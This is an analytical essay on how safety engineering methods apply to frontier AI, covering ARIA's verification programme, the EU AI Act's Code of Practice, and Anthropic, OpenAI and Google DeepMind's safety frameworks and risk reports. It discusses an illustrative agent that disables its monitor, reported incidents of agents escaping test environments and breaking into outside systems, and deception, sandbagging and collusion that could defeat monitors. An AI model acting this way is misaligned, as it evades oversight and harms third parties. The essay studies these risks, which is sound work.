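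In November 2025, Dalrymple stopped the machine learning part just before the application deadline. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that frontier models had improved faster than expected, and Dalrymple thought they would soon have the necessary skills without special training. ARIA then dropped the second round of physical applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, so a safer way of deploying it would come too late to serve its original purpose.

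Ammann became director, and Dalrymple stayed on as technical adviser. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, in *Safeguarded AI*, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient.

Cybersecurity was a natural choice because verification had already worked there. Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, had led an American military programme that used verified software, including the seL4 kernel, on real systems such as a crewed helicopter. The software withstood sustained attacks by testers. The new projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. According to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, teams work in eight-week sprints so that they can raise their targets as AI improves.

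The physical demonstrations have produced much less. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams would work on applications. HASH, a company in the programme, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. ARIA is letting existing projects finish and still lists grid balancing as a possible use, but it does not appear to have announced a guaranteed controller running in a real grid or supply chain.

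The theory teams listed in ARIA's *Funded projects* are mostly mathematicians and specialists in formal verification. They include Abate's group at Oxford and a group at York that works on probabilistic modelling, not safety cases. The alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy led a project that has closed. The change of plan has also moved the programme further from alignment. In 2024 the aim was to verify an AI controlling a physical process, but most of the new work uses AI to verify other software.

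### When AI writes the proofs

The proposal always depended on AI to do most of the proving, because people took too long. In 2024 a proponent commenting on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* predicted that AI would prove theorems as well as a person with a PhD by 2026, and the prediction has held up. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person with AI agents and consumer subscriptions built and verified a complete computer system in five weeks, from the application down to a finished chip design, although that person was a formal methods specialist who knew what needed proving. The author concludes that verification, long considered an extra cost, is essential to productivity at this speed.

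Learned controllers are still difficult to verify. Ammann warns that it may not be feasible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a grid stable. The programme hopes that AI can instead find "neural certificates", mathematical objects that imply the desired property and that a small, trusted program can check.

Writing the right specification has not become easy in the same way. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translations from ordinary language into formal statements are usually well formed but often wrong in meaning. For example, a carer might ask for the bedroom to be warm at night, and the AI might write a rule about the thermometer in the corridor. A computer could then confirm a proof that the rule is met even if the bedroom is cold. The survey also describes an experiment in which blocking most of an agent's unsafe actions did not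 reliably lead it to complete its task safely.

A proof can also fail to match the finished product. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) lists this match as one of the things any proof depends on, whoever writes it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical hardware weaknesses that the proofs did not cover.

Ammann accepts much of this, writing that trust increasingly "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is paying for software to help people find edge cases and hidden assumptions. According to Find a Tender, ARIA also set aside £3.4 million, about 6% of the budget, for social scientists to study questions such as how the people affected should agree on acceptable risks. This work overlaps with requirements validation, but the 2026 plan does not mention hazard analysis. It does mention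 safety cases, as something a regulator might accept from a supplier. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* shows how a proof could be one of several types of evidence in a safety case, with its assumptions recorded.

AI can also help write specifications, but Ammann opposes fully automating world models, because the AI might make mistakes or scheme. A deceptive AI could leave a hazard out of the model and the checker would approve the result, so the AI would not have to fake a proof. How much of this work people can safely hand over depends on how well aligned the AI is, which Ammann lists among the programme's open questions.

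## Product-safety law and standards in the EU's rules for general-purpose AI

Safeguarded AI's researchers hope to produce evidence that a regulator would accept. The European Union already has a regulator for the most capable models, the European Commission's AI Office. The office gets its powers from the AI Act of 2024, which legislators based largely on the law that keeps dangerous machines, toys and lifts off the European market.

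### How a bread slicer gets its CE mark

Under EU product-safety law, legislators set essential requirements and engineers work out the details in technical standards. For an industrial bread slicer, the law requires that nobody be able to touch the moving blade, and a standard specifies details such as the size of the gaps in the guard. The Commission asks a recognised body (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) to write the standards. It told the European Ombudsman that it reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

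The document is then a harmonised standard, and a manufacturer that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that the slicer meets the requirements the standard covers unless they find evidence otherwise. The Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2025), a note on machinery, adds that this makes it easier to obtain the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU law.

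Before attaching the mark, the manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment, a documented check against the requirements. Some products also need a check by an independent "notified body". Once slicers are on sale, market surveillance authorities can inspect them and order a recall.

A manufacturer that follows the standard does not have to argue from scratch that its slicer is safe. In this respect the system is more like DO-178C, the aviation software guideline, than like a safety case.

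### The same model for high-risk AI

The AI Act applies this model to "high-risk" AI systems. Some are safety components of products that already need an independent check. Others are used in areas the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The Act leaves cars and aircraft mostly to their own legislation.

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants must meet the essential requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which include risk management, data quality and human oversight. The European Commission confirms in its request for standards that following a harmonised standard will again give a presumption of conformity.

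All of this depends on the system's intended purpose. The purpose determines whether the software is high-risk, and the company has to assess the risks of using it for that purpose and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. For the hiring tool, these risks might include the tool rejecting qualified women or a manager never looking at the applicants it ranks last.

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and its draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The same language model can rank applicants, write a poem or look for security holes, so its developer can't name one purpose and assess the model for it. Legislators therefore added a chapter regulating the models themselves. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which the Act defines as risks of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced capabilities.

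The Act gives little detail on how developers should meet its requirements. They can follow a voluntary code of practice until a harmonised standard exists, but following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance and carries less legal weight than following a standard would.

### Five steps in the Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a company to write a framework that describes how it manages risk in general, and a report on each model with a detailed justification for releasing it. Buhl and colleagues had drawn much the same distinction between a safety framework and a safety case.

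The table shows where each step of the Code resembles two international standards and where it resembles developers' own safety frameworks. ISO 31000 gives general advice on risk management for any organisation, and ISO 14971 is the risk management standard for medical devices.

| Step | What the developer does | Like engineering standards | Like developers' frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Searches five broad types of risk, adds four fixed ones and writes scenarios | The structured search | The fixed list |
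| Analyse | Gathers outside information, tests the model, estimates probability and severity, and monitors use after release | The estimates and monitoring | The model tests |
| Decide | Compares the model with limits set in advance, allowing a safety margin | Criteria set in advance | Limits based on capabilities |
| Mitigate | Adds safeguards and repeats the assessment | The repetition | Most of the safeguards |
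| Report | Justifies the release to the AI Office, updates the report and reports serious incidents | Documentation and incident reports | Published model reports |

The four fixed risks are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation.

The overall sequence comes from engineering, but the Code leaves out two parts of ISO 14971. A medical device maker starts by writing down the intended use, which a model developer can't do in the same way. The device maker must also consider safeguards in a fixed order: a safer design, then protective measures such as alarms, then warnings and training. The Code lists filtered training data, refusals and restricted access as examples of safeguards but doesn't rank them.

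The Code requires "state-of-the-art" risk modelling but does not name a method such as STPA or FMEA. It notes that risk modelling is often called "threat modelling", a term from cybersecurity.

Developers can skip some of the work if a new model is similar to a "safe reference model" and scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. A model that was on sale before the Code came out can serve as the reference without going through the full assessment if the developer knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. This rule treats an older model as safe partly because it was already on the market.

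### Loss of control, step by step

The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Suppose a company plans to sell a coding agent that its staff also use on the company's software. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. *Identify.* The company must include loss of control because it is one of the four fixed risks. Its staff write a scenario in which the agent turns off the program that monitors it, because the monitor keeps blocking its work, and goes on changing code unobserved.
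2. *Analyse.* They collect reports of similar incidents. They then tell the agent to get past the monitor in 200 simulated tasks, after training it on similar ones in case it is hiding its ability. It succeeds in 14, or 7%. They rate a real event as "unlikely" and its harm as "severe", since the Code accepts ratings in words.
3. *Decide.* The company's framework requires extra safeguards at 10%. The testers may have missed some of the agent's ability, so the company doubles the score to 14% as a safety margin. The agent is now over the limit.
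4. *Mitigate.* Engineers move the monitor to a computer that the agent cannot change, and require a person to approve any edit to security software. In a second test the agent succeeds twice in 200 attempts, which gives 2% after doubling. The company then repeats the assessment from the first step.
5. *Report.* The company tells the AI Office why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would invalidate that judgment, such as giving the agent new tools. If the agent later copied itself to an outside computer, the company would have to report this within five days of finding out.

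The company itself chose the 10% limit, the margin and the scenario. It has to justify these choices, but another company could choose a 30% limit and still follow the Code. By contrast, the FAA sets the acceptable frequency of a catastrophic failure for every aircraft maker.

Limits based on capabilities are also less suitable for loss of control than for weapons. In a weapons attack, a person intends the harm and uses the model's skill, so it makes sense to measure that skill. In a loss of control, the model itself might act against its developer's wishes. The 7% score measures how often the agent succeeds when testers tell it to try, not how often it would try on its own. Under the Code, a company may consider a model's tendency to act this way when setting limits, but doesn't have to.

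Carlucci and colleagues object that the Code's definition is too incomplete to guide consistent oversight. It doesn't specify, for example, how quickly a shutdown must work. The arrangement they studied had a monitoring delay of 30 minutes, and an agent can do a lot of damage in that time. Their own definition therefore requires people to be able to stop or reverse the AI's changes soon enough to prevent serious harm.

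### Who wrote the safety chapter

The Commission appointed nine people to lead the drafting, none of them known mainly as a safety engineer. Their statement, on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, describes them as independent AI experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. They include Yoshua Bengio, a machine learning researcher and co-author of "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI"; Matthias Samwald, who works on AI in medicine; Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament; and Markus Anderljung of GovAI, the centre whose staff helped to write AISI's safety case template.

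Other people contributed through what the European Commission calls a multi-stakeholder process. The chapter does not name them, so it cannot show how many were engineers or standards specialists.

The text clearly contains alignment researchers' ideas. It lists misalignment, power-seeking and a model's resistance to having its goals changed as sources of risk. Its definition of deception covers a model that detects a test and deliberately does badly. Companies must include their own AI models in their lists of insider threats, which is unusual for a product in an industrial risk document.

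Engineers would recognise other parts. Companies must track near misses, meaning events that could have become serious incidents but didn't, and look for the root causes of actual incidents. They must also promote a "healthy risk culture" and assign responsibility for managing risk. These requirements should fill some of the gaps that Carlucci and colleagues found in public documents, such as who handles incidents, but they do not specify who can pause a model already in use.

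The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar enough to a safe one or the company searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. Evaluators need technical skill and expertise in the particular risk, but they don't need expertise in safety engineering. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on what else to require.

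### One finished standard

Standards specialists have a clearer role in the rules for high-risk systems. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI in June 2021, with members from industry, academia and civil society, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Five years later, the committee had completed the first standard supporting the Act, EN 18286.

EN 18286 covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to control its development and documentation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it mainly to Article 17 of the Act, and describes standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging as still to come. Digital Policy Alert reports that EN 18286 took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. A company can therefore gain a presumption that its quality management meets the Act's requirements before a harmonised standard exists for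 assessing the risks of its products.

International standards do not fill this gap. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts the general advice of ISO 31000 to AI, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how companies manage AI. But ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, so a company could follow its advice while focusing mainly on the risk of lost sales. The AI Act, like ISO 14971, instead defines risk by the probability and severity of harm.

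Carlucci and colleagues say that no established risk management standard exists for general-purpose models. They mention IEC 63187, a system safety standard in preparation, as an example of a modern approach that specialists do not think fully covers advanced AI.

### The July 2026 amendment

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed most duties for high-risk systems. The official text of the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement mainly to late standards and late arrangements for conformity assessment. Duties for uses such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

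The delay does not apply to the duties for general-purpose models. Enforceable rules therefore apply to the most capable models, which have no harmonised standard, before they apply to most of the systems that the product-safety approach was designed for.

The amendment also ties the Act more closely to existing product law. The Commission must request standards that let a manufacturer satisfy both the Act and product law at once. The Commission can also drop a duty under the Act if product law already provides equal protection. A manufacturer that could previously assess its own product can still do so after adding AI, but only if it follows standards that cover all the high-risk requirements.

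Some of the changes could help companies that build on someone else's AI. If a company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original supplier must tell the company about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing. But a supplier can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

### Requests for information

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its resources are modest. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and Pisonero Hernández reports that 40 of the Office's 140 staff work on AI safety.

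On 24 August the Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models may pose systemic risks (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*), which are the usual remedies for a dangerous product.

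Two incidents that summer gave the Office an early test. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Citing Euronews, *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. It asked, among other things, whether the companies run models in environments that the models cannot escape.

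The Commission also has a Scientific Panel of 60 experts, some with experience in engineering or technical auditing, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents. The Commission lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the panel's chair. He helped to organise the first SafeAI workshop, so at least one person from the earlier attempts to connect the fields now advises a regulator. The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer or restricted any model under these rules so far.

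### A product without a known use

One objection to this approach is that product-safety law assumes a known use. A regulator can ask whether a bread slicer is safe for cutting bread, but there is no equivalent question for a language model. If a developer does not know who will use the model and for what, its estimate of the risk may be little more than a guess.

The objection is strongest for ordinary errors. A model that invents one fact in a hundred may be harmless in a quiz but dangerous in a hospital, and only the hospital's supplier can sensibly assess that danger. The Act leaves such cases to the rules for high-risk systems, much as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

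This argument is weaker for the Code's four fixed risks. A solvent also has many uses, but a chemist can establish that it is flammable without knowing who will buy it. Likewise, a developer can test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen before choosing any customers. The amendment shows another way to write a rule without relying on intended purpose. It bans the sale of AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, whether that is the system's purpose or a reasonably foreseeable result that the maker has not taken adequate steps to prevent.

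Unlike voluntary frameworks, product-safety law also provides an outside authority, compulsory incident reports and the power to order a recall. CSET thought the Code could meaningfully improve AI safety if enough companies adopted it. The case for product-safety law is therefore good, provided regulators do not treat a test of the model as proof that every product built on it is safe.

A more serious difficulty is that product-safety duties generally begin only when a company puts something on the market, and the AI Act exempts research and testing before that point. Constantin reports that some lawyers told reporters this exemption puts the AI Office's questions about testing outside its authority. The Code is voluntary but does cover development before release, so the York group's complaint about safety arguments that begin too late applies more to the Act than to the Code.

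A bread slicer is unlikely to hurt anyone outside the factory before its maker sells it, but an AI agent can break into another organisation's computers while its developer is still testing it. Nuclear law deals with a similar problem by requiring an operator to have a licence before it starts up a reactor, whether or not it has sold any electricity. An equivalent rule for AI would require developers to show that they can contain a model before their own staff start using it.

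## Whether frontier developers changed their practice

No law yet requires developers to show that they can contain a model before their own staff use it, so internal precautions remain largely voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use terms from safety engineering, but a company can use these terms without promising anything, or write a safety document without changing any decisions. Anthropic has published the most detailed record, so most of the evidence concerns that company.

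### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version defined capability levels and the safeguards each level required to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic promised to pause development if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards for that level were ready.

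The policy first drew on safety cases in version 2.0, released in October 2024. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes that version's new way of judging models and safeguards as "inspired by safety case methodologies", which is the clearest acknowledgement of safety engineering's influence in any of the nine versions. Staff now had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a dangerous capability, instead of relying on tests chosen in advance. They also had to collect the evidence in reports on capabilities and safeguards.

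In the same revision, Anthropic dropped a sixfold buffer between its tests and the danger level, and allowed six months between full assessments instead of three. It explained that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be, though engineers would normally treat such uncertainty as a reason for a larger margin.

Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace.

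The current version's recommendations to the industry closely resemble a safety-case regime. A developer should make "a strong argument" that its models will not, for example, commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Ideally, third parties would decide which arguments were adequate, as a nuclear regulator does. But Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard regardless of what its competitors do. If it is clearly ahead of all of them, it will delay a very capable model until it has a strong argument. It will also match its close competitors' precautions if all of them can make such arguments.

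| Idea | Versions up to May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Influenced assessments from October 2024 | Recommended to the industry, binding on Anthropic only in some competitive situations |
| Hazard analysis | Lists of dangerous capabilities | Lists of capabilities, plus reports that explain the choice of threats |
| Tolerable risk | A promise to keep risks acceptable | An explanation of why benefits justify the remaining risks |
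| Independent review | Outside experts' advice from October 2024 | Compulsory for some reports, with rules on conflicts of interest |

The argument for safety has therefore become more prominent in the policy but less binding. Independent review has become more binding. In April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic's public mission, gained the power to demand an outside review, and it must approve the reviewers. Reviewers must know how tests of AI can mislead, but they don't need any background in safety engineering.

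The policy barely covers incident reporting. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, but it contains no procedure for reporting model accidents to outsiders. The duty to do so comes from California law and the EU's Code of Practice. The policy does name an officer who approves development and deployment decisions, which partly fills the gap that Carlucci and colleagues found in the public record.

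### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also became more conditional. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI promised that qualified independent parties would audit its evaluations and safeguards. The April 2025 version provides for outside testing when OpenAI decides that it is warranted and feasible. It also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and stays more cautious than the competitor.

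Google DeepMind gave safety cases a more definite role in release decisions. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework required a company governance body to find the safety case adequate before a model that had reached a critical capability level could go on general release. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. This partly addresses the York group's complaint that such arguments begin at release. However, the company still judges its own safety cases, and Feakins and colleagues include its framework among those that rely on the alignment community's version of the safety case.

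### A risk report beside a safety case

Anthropic wrote a pilot report as practice before it had to write full risk reports. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged the risk of its models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions to be "very low, but not fully negligible". One co-author was Holden Karnofsky, who had visited MIRI with Amodei and Steinhardt in 2013. Two Anthropic colleagues and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the pilot. None of the six named authors and internal reviewers is known mainly as a safety engineer.

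The first full report followed in February 2026 and the second in August. The second has 186 pages, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*. For misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out eight numbered claims, some with several sub-claims, about a model called Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. The structure is much like that of a safety case:

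| Element | Engineering safety case | Anthropic's August 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One system in a defined setting | Two models, with separate claims for use inside and outside the company |
| Main claim | Risk is below a limit set beforehand | An overall rating of the risk |
| Hazards | A systematic search and a record of each hazard | A list of pathways to harm, and a claim that this threat modelling is sufficient |
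| Argument | Claims linked down to evidence | Eight numbered claims with sub-claims |
| Design evidence | Decisions that removed or reduced hazards | A claim that the training was somewhat unlikely to produce hidden, pervasive misalignment |
| Test evidence | Tests with a known link to use | Tests of hidden abilities and an alignment assessment |
| Protective layers | Safeguards, with a check for common causes of failure | Monitoring, restricted environments and code review |
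| Objections | Refuted or accepted as remaining risk | A section on four ways the assessment could be wrong |
| Approval | Often a regulator or other authority | The chief executive and the responsible officer |

Anthropic partly addresses the York group's complaint in the sub-claim about training, because it does consider how it made the model. But Anthropic uses the training history to estimate the chance of a hidden fault, whereas an aircraft maker would also use the argument to choose a safer design.

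The largest gap is the missing limit. Anthropic can say that a risk is low, but a reader cannot check whether it is low enough. Words such as "very unlikely" also leave a lot of room. One claim is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and another is that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if it exists. Suppose, purely for illustration, that these mean a 2% chance of misalignment and a 60% chance of prevention:

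0.02 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.008

The result is 0.8%, eight times the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues gave as an example of an acceptable risk. The true figure would be lower if many such models never attempted anything catastrophic. But without an agreed limit, even a precise figure would not settle whether to use the model.

Several claims could also fail for the same reason. Anthropic draws confidence from its experience with earlier models and from the alignment assessment of the new ones. If models had learned to recognise tests some time ago, both would look more reassuring than they should. In the limitations section, Anthropic acknowledges that models may notice tests more often than it believes. Anthropic also has its own model, Claude, review the risk assessment. That may catch mistakes, but an engineer would not count it as an independent check on Claude's safety.

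### The outside reviewers

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

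Anthropic's policy would not allow that veto in a full external review, because it lets reviewers publish anything that isn't confidential. The policy requires a full review only when a report covers a model that can largely automate AI research and the report also omits information important to judging the risk. METR had received more help with a different section of the February report. The evidence listed in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* includes answers to more than two dozen questions and a draft of an internal review.

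The reports have made some problems public. Mowshowitz, who was sceptical of them at first, came to value how much Anthropic disclosed voluntarily. For example, Anthropic introduced classifiers, programs that block requests for help with biological weapons, in May 2025, but they did not run on its contractors' 133 million conversations before April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An engineer would want to know why nobody closed this gap for eleven months, even if no contractor tried to build a weapon.

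The August report also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic misalignment from "very low" to "low". Under Anthropic's policy, the test is whether the benefits justify the risk. In an industry with a fixed risk limit, someone would have to check whether the new level was still permitted.

The timing also differs, because Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months rather than with each model. When Claude Opus 4.6 was released in February 2026, Anthropic had already prepared a report on the model's potential for sabotage but planned to publish it shortly after the launch. The public therefore could not challenge the report's argument before release, although Anthropic's managers could use it.

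### Three layers that fail together

"Defence in depth" is the engineering idea that developers have adopted most readily. In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby complained that safety frameworks ignored it. By 2025, OpenAI was listing it as a core principle of its approach to safety, and Google DeepMind was using it to explain how it protects against misuse. The term is also common in computer security, so the companies may not have learned it from people who design aircraft or reactors.

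Suppose a developer has three layers of protection: training that discourages dangerous acts, a monitor that looks for them and a person who reviews whatever the monitor lets through. Each layer misses 10% of dangerous acts. As in the calculation for York's diagram, independent layers would let through one dangerous act in 1,000 (0.1³). If the layers are fully correlated, they all miss the same acts, and one in ten gets through, as it would with a single layer.

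Real layers probably lie somewhere in between. Let c be the chance that a shared cause, such as a convincing false explanation by the model, defeats all three layers at once. When there is no shared cause, each layer fails separately with probability q. To keep each layer's total failure rate at 10%:

c + (1 − c)q = 0.1

The chance that all three fail is then:

c + (1 − c)q³

| Chance of a shared cause (c) | Each layer's failure rate | Dangerous acts that pass all three layers, per 100,000 |
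|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100 |
| 1% | 10% | 1,074 |
| 5% | 10% | 5,014 |
| 10% | 10% | 10,000 |

A shared cause that arises only 1% of the time makes the system almost 11 times worse. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would only lower the number from 1,074 to about 1,007. The developer would gain much more by removing the shared cause, for example by having the reviewer judge the code without reading the model's explanation.

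A developer that tested each layer separately would measure 10% in every row, so it has to attack the layers together to learn which row it is in. Readers can easily mistake a test of one part for a test of the whole. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) about the Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic corrected it to clarify that testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system.

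### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

In October 2025, Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked which alignment techniques have the same weaknesses. As far as they knew, no one had studied this question specifically, although engineers had long looked for common causes of failure in other systems. They considered seven conditions that could defeat a technique:

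- Developers will not accept its cost or the loss of performance.
- AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- Models start to deceive their trainers early in training.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- Good behaviour in training turns into dangerous behaviour elsewhere.

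The first condition is about the company, not the technique, and an STPA analyst would include it for the same reason as a manager who rewards hurried approvals. The table counts the conditions that Dung and Mai marked as a problem for each technique:

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People's ratings guide training | 5 | 0 |
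| AI feedback | Another model's ratings guide training | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue in front of a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter patterns inside a model | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | People divide hard tasks among weaker AIs, then train on the results | 2 | 0 |

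The first three techniques fit easily into how companies already train models, but the same five conditions could defeat all of them. A developer that combined the three might seem to have three layers of protection, yet early deception could defeat every layer. By contrast, debate and representation engineering have only one definite weakness in common, dangerous behaviour outside training, so Dung and Mai recommend finding out whether these two techniques can work together. They would often favour a less reliable technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest.

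The study is closer to an FMEA than to a measurement. Dung and Mai relied on the literature and their own judgement, and they call the results exploratory. Even if deception could defeat two techniques, they might miss different deceptive acts, so c cannot be estimated from the table. Some entries are also doubtful. The table lists iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the text that it may be prone to both.

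They also left out monitoring, safety tests and restrictions on what a model can do, all of which developers rely on heavily. These might provide more independence than another kind of training. The restrictions on a locked-down computer, for instance, do not depend on the model's honesty, although someone has to configure them correctly.

### STPA at Google

Google has used a more demanding engineering method, STPA, outside model development. *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, a 2024 article by Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss, describes how the company's site reliability engineers, who keep services such as Search and Gmail running, adopted it. The article's example is a program that reduces a service's allowance of computing resources when the service appears to need less. Reducing the allowance is dangerous if the usage figures are wrong, even if the program works as designed.

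The method suits this work because the engineers can list the commands and the feedback, and because they own the whole system and can change it. A group at Google Research had studied STPA for machine learning two years earlier, so people in more than one part of the company knew the method.

There is no public evidence that Google has used STPA in developing its models. Google DeepMind's framework starts from critical capabilities, not from unsafe commands in a control structure, and Google does not appear to have published an STPA of a Gemini model. Its engineers may well use the method on the computers that run Gemini. That could reveal a fault that takes the service offline, but they would not necessarily check whether the model deceives its users. Google's experience shows that a large AI company has the resources to use STPA and can find it useful, which weakens the excuse that the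 method is impractical at this scale.

### Incidents that changed decisions

OpenAI's clearest change of plan was pausing model training after its agent broke into Hugging Face in summer 2026. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the breach had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He also called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The pause was a real decision with real drawbacks for OpenAI, but the company made it in response to an incident rather than an analysis that predicted one.

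Anthropic also changed its practices after Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a testing partner had mistakenly connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search for further cases. The company first looked through about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

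Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames both the company's operational security and the models' behaviour. Claude had engaged in motivated reasoning and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. This diagnosis connects the two fields' concerns better than most of their joint projects did. A safety engineer would examine the faulty connection, while an alignment researcher would examine why the model carried on. Either a proper connection or a more cautious model might have prevented the harm.

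The incidents also show a weakness in layered protection. Anthropic had turned off the cyberattack safeguards that its released models have, as is usual in such tests. That made isolation from the internet much more important, and all four incidents came from tests built by the same partner. A hazard analysis would probably have included an accidental internet connection, since wrong settings are an ordinary fault. Neither company has said that it did one beforehand.

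### The November 2026 delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The decision did not follow directly from an accident. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on advancing its models to safety-related projects, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

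Dario Amodei, who had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" ten years earlier, announced the delay in an essay. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei gave two main reasons for the delay, to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft and to improve its alignment. He wrote that no incident had caused it. Anthropic had decided the next generation needed a higher standard than the company could then meet.

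That passage cites neither a hazard analysis nor a safety case. It also doesn't define the higher standard or explain how Anthropic will know in January that it has met the standard. Engineers do stop projects for this kind of reason, but they can normally point to a requirement the system failed.

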